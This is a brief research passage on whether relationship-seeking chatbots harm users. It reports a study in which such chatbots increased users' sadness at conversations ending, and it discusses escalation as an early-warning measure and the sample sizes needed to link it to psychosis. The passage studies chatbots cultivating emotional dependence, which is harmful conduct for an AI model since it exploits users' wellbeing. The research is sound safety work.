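Kirk and colleagues followed people across sessions, and 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that relationship-seeking chatbots caused one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with chatbots that avoided relationships. The evidence is borderline because the p-value of 0.025 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Nobody has shown that the pattern leads to clinical harm.

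Escalation is still more promising than a single score for early warning and for studying how harm develops, especially when researchers measure it in the person as well as in the chat. But it could miss people who deteriorate suddenly, hide their thoughts or stop answering as they get worse. It is not a surrogate endpoint, because no study appears to have tested whether a chatbot's effect on escalation predicts its effect on suicide or psychosis.

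A first step would be to test whether escalation predicts psychosis better than the latest score alone. A study of both measures would need about 20 new cases, by the rule of thumb of ten events per variable. That would require about 74,000 person-years of follow-up in the general population, or about 130 patients at clinical high risk followed for a year, since 15% of such patients become psychotic within a year.
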